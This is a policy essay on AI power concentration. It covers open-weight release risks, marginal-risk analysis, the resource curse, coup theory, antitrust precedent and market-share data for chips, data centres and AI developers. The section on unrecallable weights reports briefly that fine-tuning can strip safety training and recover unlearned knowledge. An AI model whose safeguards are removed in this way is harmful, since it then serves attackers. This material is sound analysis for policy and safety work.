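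Restricting access to dangerous models is a much milder remedy. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that developers should not publish the weights of some future models, at least at first. Instead, they suggested releasing models in stages and giving researchers and auditors special access. They accepted that publishing ordinary software has mostly helped defenders, who find flaws and fix them. But flaws in an AI model take longer to study and are often hard to fix, and a malicious user has no reason to install the fix. They thought the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough for the most extreme harms.

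Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, treat the most dangerous AI like material for weapons of mass destruction. They want governments to track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, and to agree never to allow the release of weights for models as capable as expert virologists. They believe that attackers have the advantage over defenders in biology and infrastructure. A pathogen spreads while scientists look for a cure, and power and water systems can go unpatched for years because operators cannot switch them off or the software's maker has gone out of business.

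However, they oppose an American project to monopolise advanced AI, because rivals would try to sabotage it. They suggest that publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, since terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to use a biological weapon. Their approach would leave powerful AI with several states and keep it from terrorists. This avoids a monopoly, but ordinary people would still depend on those states to behave well.

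### What limits each kind of misuse

A single value of p hides large differences between kinds of misuse. Anyone can write a false news story, with or without AI, but getting people to read and believe it is harder. Distribution and attention therefore limit misinformation more than writing does, and a model that writes a thousand stories does not reach a thousand times as many readers. AI would add more to the threat if it could also give people reasons to listen, for example by running convincing fake accounts or adapting the message to each reader.

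Almost nothing stops people from making and using fake intimate images. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) noted in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that many prominent image models could already run on an iPhone or a MacBook. Making an image takes little skill, and showing it to a few classmates, or threatening to, is enough to hurt the victim, even if everyone knows it is fake.

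A capable model can remove a much larger share of the obstacles to hacking than to a biological attack, because hacking requires skill but almost no materials. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), point out that a biological attacker needs materials, specialised equipment, and practical know-how that is hard to learn from instructions. A model can explain a procedure but can't supply the equipment, and only laboratory trials can show how much its explanations help a novice.

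The easiest harms to cause usually could not devastate a civilisation. The argument from numbers therefore justifies restrictions on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues propose only if AI removes the main obstacle to some catastrophic harm. Attacks on infrastructure are the clearest candidate. The case for biological attacks is less clear, but they could do more harm.

### The marginal-risk test

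Kapoor and colleagues propose a six-step test for assessing the marginal risk of an open-weight model, and they apply it to fake intimate images. The test works the same way for an invented news story, such as one claiming on the eve of an election that a candidate has withdrawn.

| Step | Fake news story | Fake intimate image |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the threat and who is behind it | A campaign worker posts a story that a rival has withdrawn | A pupil turns an ordinary photograph of a classmate into a nude picture |
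| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Anyone can write such a story in minutes | People have long used Photoshop for this, and a Telegram bot using older techniques made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| 3. Assess existing defences | The candidate can deny it, journalists can check it and platforms can remove it | Platforms can take down known images but have little control over private, encrypted chats |
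| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | AI saves a little time on one story, but could add more to a large campaign | Someone can adapt an open model to one victim, and people without skill can then use it; real cases have already caused harm |
| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | Denials and removals work the same way whoever wrote the story | Nobody can withdraw a model that runs on a phone, but authorities can go after specially adapted models and the images themselves |
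| 6. State the assumptions | Attention stays scarce, and AI does not supply a crowd of convincing fake accounts | Existing models stay in circulation even if new ones have better safeguards |

The marginal risk is low for the single news story and, as Kapoor and colleagues conclude, considerable for the image. The false story could still do more harm to society, for example by changing an election, but the model has added little if the campaign worker could have written it just as well without AI.

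Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven studies of misuse and found that six had left out part of the analysis. The dangers might still be real, but those studies had not shown that open models increased them. In February 2024 the group judged that open models added little risk in the search for software flaws. That judgement is now out of date. It assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and in 2026 two of its members, Narayanan and Kapoor, accepted that AI might upset this balance.

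The test can also fail over a series of releases. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that small increases in risk can compound even when each release looks acceptable. Suppose every new model makes some kind of attack 10 per cent more likely than it was with the models already available. After ten releases, the attack is about 2.6 times as likely as at the start. Developers therefore need to compare a new model with a fixed starting point as well as with its predecessor.

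### The reply that restriction creates the power it fears

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) argues that the greatest risks of a technology come from the people who control it. Six weeks later, in July 2023, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, replied to a proposal to license frontier models. His reply, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023), explains how safety rules could make the people who control AI more powerful.

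He argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that it will never cause harm. The only way to prevent misuse is to give the public a narrow service instead of the full model, but people inside the company still have the full model. If AI becomes as powerful as its makers predict, everyone who wants power will try to train such a model, steal one, or get a job where they can control one. The board that grants the licences could become the most powerful group in the world.

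Howard would rather regulate harmful uses, secure equipment such as DNA printers, and make people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He also argues that most people would use powerful AI to create and protect. People who make the argument from numbers already accept this, so it is a good reply only if the well-meaning majority can stop the few who attack. Howard thought there was time to find out, and cited an estimate that transformative artificial general intelligence had less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. AI has since advanced much faster than that estimate suggested.

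In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explain how the majority could protect itself, using the example of phishing, in which a fraudster's message tricks someone into giving away a password. A model can't distinguish a request for a persuasive marketing email from a request for a fraudulent one, and if it refuses both, it becomes useless to honest customers. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work better, and they work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent defence is to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

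They call this approach resilience and prefer it to nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. Nonproliferation increases market concentration and depends on a single barrier. In their 2026 essay, they argue that it can delay the spread of these capabilities by a few months at most, because open-weight models follow so closely behind closed ones. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, a society that had relied on the barrier would have few other defences. They point out that software for finding flaws has outperformed unaided humans for years and anyone could download it, but defenders used it too, and computer systems became safer.

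Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the history is less comforting than it sounds. When computer worms first spread across the internet, attackers had the advantage for a time, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites. Resilience also requires governments to pass laws, spend money and coordinate many agencies, which the US government does badly. Schools and hospitals still have weak defences, and a few months' warning could help them if somebody used the time to fix their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and describe Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, as important but insufficient.

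The choice between resilience and restriction therefore depends on how fast the system under attack can adapt. A browser that updates itself every few weeks can keep up with attackers, but a water plant that cannot stop for repairs may not, and a population without a vaccine cannot. Resilience works well against phishing but less well against the attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues fear most.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski proposed a middle course between publishing everything and leaving the frontier to a few companies. He accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and build biological weapons, but he objects to private companies deciding who may do frontier research. His example is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing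 system. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make.

He wants public and philanthropic money to fund a research commons where scientists from many institutions could use state-of-the-art models and enough computing power to work at the frontier. Its budget would not match those of the largest companies, but more people outside them would understand the technology and could check the companies' claims.

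Limiting access to researchers might be attractive because it could reduce the total risk. By the formula, if 5,000 researchers had access and each had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, the total risk would be about 0.5 per cent, compared with 63 per cent for a million users with the same individual risk. Experts would be better at causing harm than ordinary users, so their individual risk could be higher, but the commons could check who they were. Someone would still have to choose the researchers, and that person would have some of the power that Konwinski wants to spread.

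### Weights that nobody can recall

Supporters of restriction also object to all three proposals on the grounds that a company can't undo an open release, whereas it can still publish a closed model later. Tse and colleagues make this point in a framework from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. Z.AI's warning is more persuasive because the company has a commercial interest in open release.

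Safeguards trained into a model offer little protection once its weights are released. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. Some researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others have recovered it by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Ordinary users do not need to know how to do this, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model.

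A better method is to leave dangerous material out of the original training data. Models trained this way are much more resistant to tampering and perform just as well on unrelated tasks. But an attacker can still give the model the missing information when using it, and researchers don't yet know exactly which material produces which abilities.

The largest open models also need expensive computers and expert staff to run or modify, so Tse and colleagues expect most misuse of them to come from well-resourced actors. This weakens the argument from numbers, since millions of people may be allowed to download a model that only a few can run. People who can't run it themselves can rent access from a hosting company, which may be able to monitor them even though the original developer can't.

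Tse and colleagues would allow full release of frontier weights when the risk remains acceptable even after someone has removed the safeguards, and would suspend release when a model crosses a red line in an area such as biological weapons. For models between these two cases, they favour release in stages. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3, giving it first to selected security partners and then to a wider group of users, and publishing the weights only after completing its safety evaluations.

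Howard's objection still applies to any delay, because publishing the weights later would not remove the advantage a company gained while it alone had them.

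## What history shows about rulers who do not need the public

No ruler has ever been able to do without other people, so no historical case tests the argument about AI directly. The nearest cases are states funded mainly by oil. Oil brings in a lot of money and takes few workers to produce, so a government that owns the oil still needs officials and soldiers but can pay them without taxing most of its citizens.

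Political scientists call such countries rentier states, because they live on rents, meaning income from owning a resource. The political version of the resource-curse hypothesis is that this income makes governments less democratic. It draws on the argument, made by many historians, that people in early modern England and France demanded representation because kings wanted to tax them. A government that hardly taxes anyone may never face that demand. It can also spend its oil money on favours for possible opponents, or on police to control them.

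### Does oil make countries less democratic?

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether oil exports, as a share of a country's economy, predicted its democracy score five years later, on a scale from 0 to 10. He used data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, and allowed for each country's income, its earlier score, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

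Reliance on oil predicted less democracy. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait would score about 1.5 points lower on democracy because of it. The effect was larger in poor countries. In Ross's model, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year lowers the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income is $800 a year, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

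Exports of food and other crops had no such effect. This fits the idea that rulers' dependence on people matters, since farming employs many more people than oil for the same value of exports, and most of the money goes to private producers. Ross also found that countries were more democratic when more of their revenue came from taxes on people and companies. But controlling for this tax share reduced the effect of oil by only 17 per cent, so the lack of taxpayers seems to explain only a small part of it. Ross calls his tests of the causes suggestive, not conclusive.

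A comparison between countries can mislead, because oil states may differ from others in ways that nobody measured. Ross reports in a footnote that when he compared each country only with itself over time, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect.

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Haber and Menaldo used data from 1800 to 2006 to examine 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. More resource income went with less democracy in eight countries and more democracy in 19, while the other 26 had no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

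In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and objected that Haber and Menaldo had mostly studied the wrong period. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Then governments nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. The difference remained when Andersen and Ross compared each country with itself over time.

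They also objected that the 53 countries needed a comparison group. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil changed much more, so oil probably did not help the oil states become more democratic.

The size of oil's effect on democracy is uncertain. Andersen and Ross estimate that a large rise in oil income, about $2,600 per person, lowers a country's democracy score over five years by one point out of 100, assuming oil began to matter in 1980, or by 4.7 points, assuming it began to matter in 1984. They admit they cannot prove nationalisation caused the change. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy.

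Oil probably helps dictators stay in power, as Ross also concluded in his 2013 review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*. Oil has less effect on countries that are already democratic, and Andersen and Ross cite studies that found no average effect on them. This is somewhat reassuring for people worried about AI in the United States or Europe.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *Intelligence Curse* that AI could affect governments as oil has. Like 80,000 Hours, they expect governments to have less reason to spend on their citizens once most public revenue comes from AI, and they suggest tracking the sources of public revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia.

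They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. An oil-rich ruler still needs people to run the army and the civil service, but AI and robots might replace them. Oil can also run out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries.

Drago and Laine's own examples show how much the results can vary. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people remained very poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers' policies depend on what they think threatens their hold on power.

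Norway did better than either. It has saved more than $300,000 per citizen from its oil, but it was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found any. Drago and Laine doubt that many countries could copy it.

The comparison with oil has two weaknesses. First, private companies currently receive most of the income from AI. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little harm to democracy while companies took the profits, and the harm began when governments took them. AI would resemble the later period only if governments taxed it heavily or took it over. Second, the oil studies use democracy scores, which measure how a country chooses and limits its government. A score would hardly change if a company became too powerful for the government to control, so the studies provide little evidence about company power.

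The other weakness of the oil evidence is that a ruler with oil money can do without taxpayers but still needs soldiers. Losing that one kind of dependence seems to do democracy modest harm, at least in autocracies. The harm could be much greater if a ruler needed nobody, but no country has been in that position, so studying more oil states would not show how much greater.

### Why elites gave people the vote

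*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) explains why rulers gave away some of their power. In its model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. The poor can sometimes revolt and take the elite's property, though the fighting destroys part of it. At other times they are too disorganised to try.

When a revolt is possible, the elite can offer the poor money or the vote. Money costs the elite less because they can stop paying once the danger has passed. The poor know this, so they may refuse the money. The vote is worth more to them because it lets them set taxes every year.

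Let G be what a poor person gains from one year of redistribution, and q the chance that a revolt will be possible in any later year. Let β, a number below 1, be how much people value a gain next year compared with the same gain now. The elite pay only when a revolt is possible, so the offer of money is worth

G × (1 + βq/(1 − β)).

The vote brings G every year, so it is worth

G/(1 − β).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that G is 1, β is 0.9 and a successful revolt would be worth 5 to the poor. The vote is worth 10 to them, enough to prevent a revolt. If a revolt is rarely possible, with q at 0.1, the offer of money is worth only 1.9, and the elite must grant the vote. If a revolt is usually possible, with q at 0.9, the offer is worth 9.1, and the elite can keep power by paying. A well-organised poor majority, which can threaten revolt more often, is therefore less likely to get the vote.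 Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent by 1927, and income inequality fell after 1871. Revolutions in France and parts of Germany in 1848 preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands, as Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* recounts. This timing fits the model, but Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably also contributed, especially to votes for women.

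If AI made revolt hopeless, the elite in this model would offer the public neither money nor the vote. This prediction follows partly from the assumption that elites act only out of self-interest. The model also has little bearing on countries where people can already vote, because it assumes that nobody can take the vote away.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000), democracy may not last because redistribution gives the rich a reason to stage a coup. *Democratization or Repression* adds that small concessions can look like weakness and encourage further demands, so an elite may have to choose between full democracy and repression. If AI made repression easy and reliable, elites would find it more attractive.

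### Coups and the loyalty of soldiers

Even without AI, a small group can sometimes take over a country without the public's support if enough soldiers go along. In *Seizing Power*, Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Davidson uses this theory in his account of AI-enabled coups.

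If a coup depends on two regiments, it succeeds when both join and fails when both stay loyal. If they split, they may have to fight each other, so each tries to guess what the other will do and do the same. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that soldiers find it hard to tell whether a coup is winning, and that picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous. Singh found that coups were much more likely to succeed when the plotters could make themselves appear to be in control.

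AI would remove this guessing if every machine obeyed one commander. If several officers each commanded some of the machines, the officers would still have to guess about one another, which supports Forethought's proposal to divide command. But a plotter might need to win over only ten officers instead of thousands of soldiers, so divided command would probably protect a country less well than a human army does.

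### The Bell patents

Governments have sometimes made a dominant technology company share what it controlled. In the 1950s the Bell System ran most of the American telephone network and also made telephone equipment. The US government sued it for shutting competitors out of the equipment market, and they settled in 1956 with a consent decree, an agreement that a court can enforce. The decree held Bell accountable in Bovens's sense by requiring it to license all its existing patents free of charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

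*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared later inventions that built on Bell's patents with those that built on similar patents from other companies. The decree led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. In a 2017 version of the study, the increase in follow-on innovation was 17 per cent and came mainly from young and small companies.

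Bell still dominated the telephone business, which may be why free patents had so little effect there. An AI company that had to license its models could likewise remain dominant if it kept control of the data centres or the software through which people use the models.

An order to publish a closed model's secret weights would give them to criminals as well as competitors. Sharing Bell's patents did not carry this risk, because the patents were already public and competitors lacked only permission to use the inventions. An order to sell supervised access, as Cotra proposes, would avoid some of that danger, but the government would find it harder to enforce if its own courts and army ran on the company's AI.

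## Measurements of who controls AI and who gains from it

No company dominates AI as clearly as Bell dominated the American telephone business, because different companies lead at different layers. Nvidia designs most of the chips, Google owns the most computing power, and OpenAI probably used more computing power than any other frontier developer at the end of 2025.

Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much AI computing power exists, who owns it and who uses it. It measures computing power relative to the H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, so a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations per second counts as 2.3 H100s. Chip companies don't consistently publish their sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on reported revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports. For many chips, the true figure could be 50% higher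 than the estimate or a third lower.

### Chips

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Voronoi's chart *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, from a series sponsored by the company Terzo, gives shipments for the last quarter of 2025. These figures can be used to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, which is the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a market of ten equal companies scores 1,000 (10 × 10²).

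| Chip designer | Shipments (H100 equivalents) | Share (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.6 | 4,298 |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6 | 467 |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0 | 25 |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9 | 24 |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9 | 9 |
| Total | 4,515,000 | 100 | 4,823 |

The index is about 4,800. Dividing 10,000 by it gives 2.1, so the market is about as concentrated as one split equally between two companies.

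But the answer depends on what counts as the market. In 2025 Google was the only direct buyer of its own chips, and Amazon also designs chips for its own data centres, so a company buying chips had to choose mainly among the other three designers. Without Google and Amazon, Nvidia's share rises to 89 per cent and the index to about 8,000.

Nvidia's biggest customers are trying to depend on it less. Microsoft introduced its second AI chip in January 2026 and Meta planned to start producing one of its own in September, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*. Nvidia may therefore lose some market share, but mostly to companies that already own a large part of the world's data centres.

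In China, which supplier leads depends on the unit of measurement. Nvidia has 55 per cent of the Chinese market and Huawei nearly 20 per cent when counted in cards, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported by Tom's Hardware. When counted in computing power, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia there, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). This may be partly because many of Nvidia's cards in China are weaker versions it designed to comply with US export rules.

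### Data centres

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million, according to an article on longform.social. The estimates leave out some owners, and outside investors own part of some data centres that Epoch AI assigns to a single company.

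Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or computing power that they rent abroad. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, but it would take millions to close much of the gap with the American companies.

Computing power is distributed slightly differently by location than by ownership. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Location matters most for government power, because a government can inspect or seize a data centre on its territory, whoever owns it.

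The companies that build the best-known models often rent their chips from other companies. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, while Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates separately how much computing power each frontier developer used in December 2025. OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.62 million. Google DeepMind's figure is especially uncertain and could be between 1 million and 2.5 million, because Google doesn't say how it divides its chips among its laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers.

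If these five developers were the whole market, the index would be about 2,200, less than half the figure for chips. The chip market is considerably more concentrated than the market for AI development, though much of the public argument about concentration is about the developers.

If Google's 5 million H100 equivalents are a quarter of the world's AI computing power, the total is about 20 million, and the five frontier developers used a little under a third of it. Much of the rest runs other products. Google and Meta, for instance, use AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see, which gives them influence over the public that counts of chatbot users don't include.

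OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, which makes it harder for newcomers to catch up. A developer with 1 million H100 equivalents could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023.

### Who sells the models

Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites research from MIT and Georgia Tech which found that closed models account for about 80 per cent of use and 96 per cent of revenue. Closed models therefore earn about six times as much as open ones for the same amount of use (96/80 compared with 4/20). Revenue is a poor guide to how much people use open-weight models, since someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may pay nobody for it.

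Investors publish market figures too, such as the claim that three companies account for 88 per cent of business use of AI. An investor with a stake in one of those companies benefits if customers and other investors think the company is winning, so these figures need independent confirmation.

Customers often buy a model through a cloud company instead of directly from its developer. Amazon used to sell Anthropic's Claude but not OpenAI's models, and Microsoft sold OpenAI's models but not Claude. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reports that both companies now sell both, while Google sells Claude and its own Gemini. This makes it easier for a business to change models without moving its data to another cloud. It also strengthens the three largest clouds, because other cloud companies cannot sell these models, which bring in most of the industry's revenue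 from software developers.

### How close the competition is

Open-weight models are the main alternative for customers who don't want to depend on a closed one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) matched each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model that had scored at least as well on an index of AI ability, and measured the lag as the time between the two.

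On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. It was only 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. Comparing models on the day of their release is fairer, and by that measure there is no steady trend:

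- Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) was 71 days behind.
- DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) was 130 days behind.
- Kimi K3 (July 2026) was 95 days behind.
- Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) was 64 days behind.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI found that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, the highest-scoring open-weight model in cybersecurity, did only about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

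The measured lag between open-weight models and the frontier also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This may be because some developers train their models on material that resembles the public questions, which would make open-weight models look closer to the frontier on public tests than they are.

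A three-month lag matters little to a company that wants a model to answer customers' letters, but even a short lead can be a large advantage in hacking and AI research.

Measured by test scores instead of time, the gap between open models and OpenAI's models has narrowed. SemiAnalysis combined four tests and gave Meta's open model Llama 2 a score of 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the open model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

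Open-weight models also put pressure on prices. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it charged $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that this was half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On the index he cites, Opus 5.5 scored 58 and K3.1 Pro scored 55, ahead of models from OpenAI and Google.

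The closed developers' models also perform similarly to one another. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index, with Google's best model not far behind. Anthropic took the lead in November with Claude Fable 5.2. If any of these developers doubled its prices, its customers would have a good reason to switch to another.

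The record on new entrants is mixed. In 2023, a new set of challengers seemed ready to disrupt the market, according to *Artificial Power*, a 2025 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. By 2025, the only two of them on the institute's list of important companies were OpenAI, which Microsoft backs, and Anthropic, which Amazon and Google back. Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.AI have since come close to the frontier. Their progress is better evidence of competition than Ergo, because Amazon was already one of the largest owners of AI chips.

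Even a successful newcomer may not have enough computing power to serve its customers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run the model on their own machines. In the West, these companies are often the large cloud providers, which host open-weight models alongside closed ones. When a customer switches from a closed model to an open one, the closed model's developer loses revenue, but the owner of the data centre may not.

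### Who makes money

Building frontier models is expensive. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to computing power for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Brookings cites a projection by the consulting firm McKinsey that the world could spend over $5 trillion on AI data centres by 2030.

Much of this money goes to the owners of data centres, and from them to Nvidia and other chip companies. Google and Amazon can profit when Anthropic rents their chips and if their shares in Anthropic rise in value. Google also competes with Anthropic for customers, so it benefits to some extent whichever of the two sells more.

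The developers' own profits are much less certain. The AI Now Institute reported in 2025 that OpenAI had lost $5 billion and that Anthropic had burned through $5.6 billion, while investors valued the two companies at $300 billion and $61.5 billion. It judged that no profitable uses of the technology were in sight. That judgement has held up poorly. By September 2026, demand for Anthropic's models was growing so fast that the company had to find more computing power. But the losses do complicate the question of who gains, because while a company sells its services below cost, its customers gain at the expense of its investors.

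A valuation is a guess about future profits and can fall quickly. The drop in AI shares in autumn 2026 reduced many owners' paper wealth, but they kept their chips, data centres and customers. Marciniak makes a similar point about the telecommunications and internet boom of the late 1990s, when investors overpaid for networks that remained useful after prices collapsed. A crash could even increase concentration if the richest companies bought assets that weaker ones could no longer afford to keep.

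The people who own this wealth are harder to identify. Pension funds hold shares in Google, Microsoft and Nvidia on behalf of millions of savers, while founders, employees and early investors own large stakes in the newer developers. Owning shares does not always bring control, because some shares carry many more votes than others, as at Anthropic. Savers who hold shares through a pension fund receive some of the profits but have almost no say in how a company trains or releases its models.

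### Effects on inequality

Experiments have found that generative AI can make individual workers more productive, but they do not show who keeps the gains. Marciniak points to economic models in which automation raises both output and inequality, because few people own the machines and the economy is slow to create new tasks for people. Companies with market power can also keep more of the savings as profit instead of lowering prices.

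The best available evidence on jobs comes from studies of industrial robots, and it differs between countries. In the United States, employment and wages fell in the areas most exposed to robots. In Germany, manufacturing lost jobs, but total local employment did not fall as much because services grew and fewer young people went into factory work. In Japan, cheaper robots led companies to produce more and employ more people. Marciniak concludes that there is no universal rate of job loss, and that national averages can hide serious harm to particular places.

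These studies are only a rough guide to AI. A factory robot does a few physical tasks, while a frontier model can help with many kinds of office work at once, and a company can start using it without building anything. AI could therefore affect more workers much faster, or raise the productivity of so many that demand for their work grows. We can't tell from the robot studies which effect will be larger.

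Some of the burdens of AI have already fallen on people who don't own AI companies. Data centres compete with new housing for electricity in parts of London, and Ohio has introduced special tariffs so that data centres carry more of the financial risk of expanding the grid. In Santiago, Chile, residents have fought over the water that data centres need for cooling. These cases show that local people can bear burdens while the profits go elsewhere, but they don't measure how much AI has added to inequality overall. Measuring that would require data on wages, prices and share ownership over several years, and a way to separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period.

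### Why market share is a poor measure of power

A company's share of sales does not reflect models it has not released. Raschka could compare only public models, and he notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a company used a much stronger model internally to hack or to design weapons, as Forethought fears, its market share might not change.

Shares can also hide dependence on a single supplier further down the chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Marciniak describes its position in that technology as unique. ASML does not appear in the table of chip designers above, although every designer of leading chips depends on it. However, ASML relies on its own specialised suppliers, and governments can restrict its exports. Marciniak calls this "asymmetric interdependence", meaning that everyone in the chain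 needs others but some can do more harm by refusing to cooperate.

Sales figures do not measure political influence. The AI Now Institute describes technology companies lobbying for more data centres, seeking government subsidies and contracts, and presenting regulation as a threat to innovation. A company with few customers but close ties to a government could have more power than the market leader.

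Finally, how much power a market share gives a company depends on how easily customers can leave. Brookings mentions that when OpenAI changed the way other software connects to its GPT-3.5 model, hundreds of applications had to go through costly migrations. If customers could leave overnight, a large share would give a company much less power over them. Market share can therefore overstate power, whereas in the other three cases it tends to understate it.

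Brookings, the AI Now Institute and Marciniak agree that a few companies have too much control, but disagree about how to fix it. Brookings believes that AI could raise productivity more than anything since electrification, provided nobody controls the bottlenecks in data, computing power and models. Its remedy is open access, so that many companies can build applications. Measurements of competition matter a great deal to this argument because much of the problem Brookings describes should shrink if open-weight models stay close to the frontier and computing power becomes easier to obtain.

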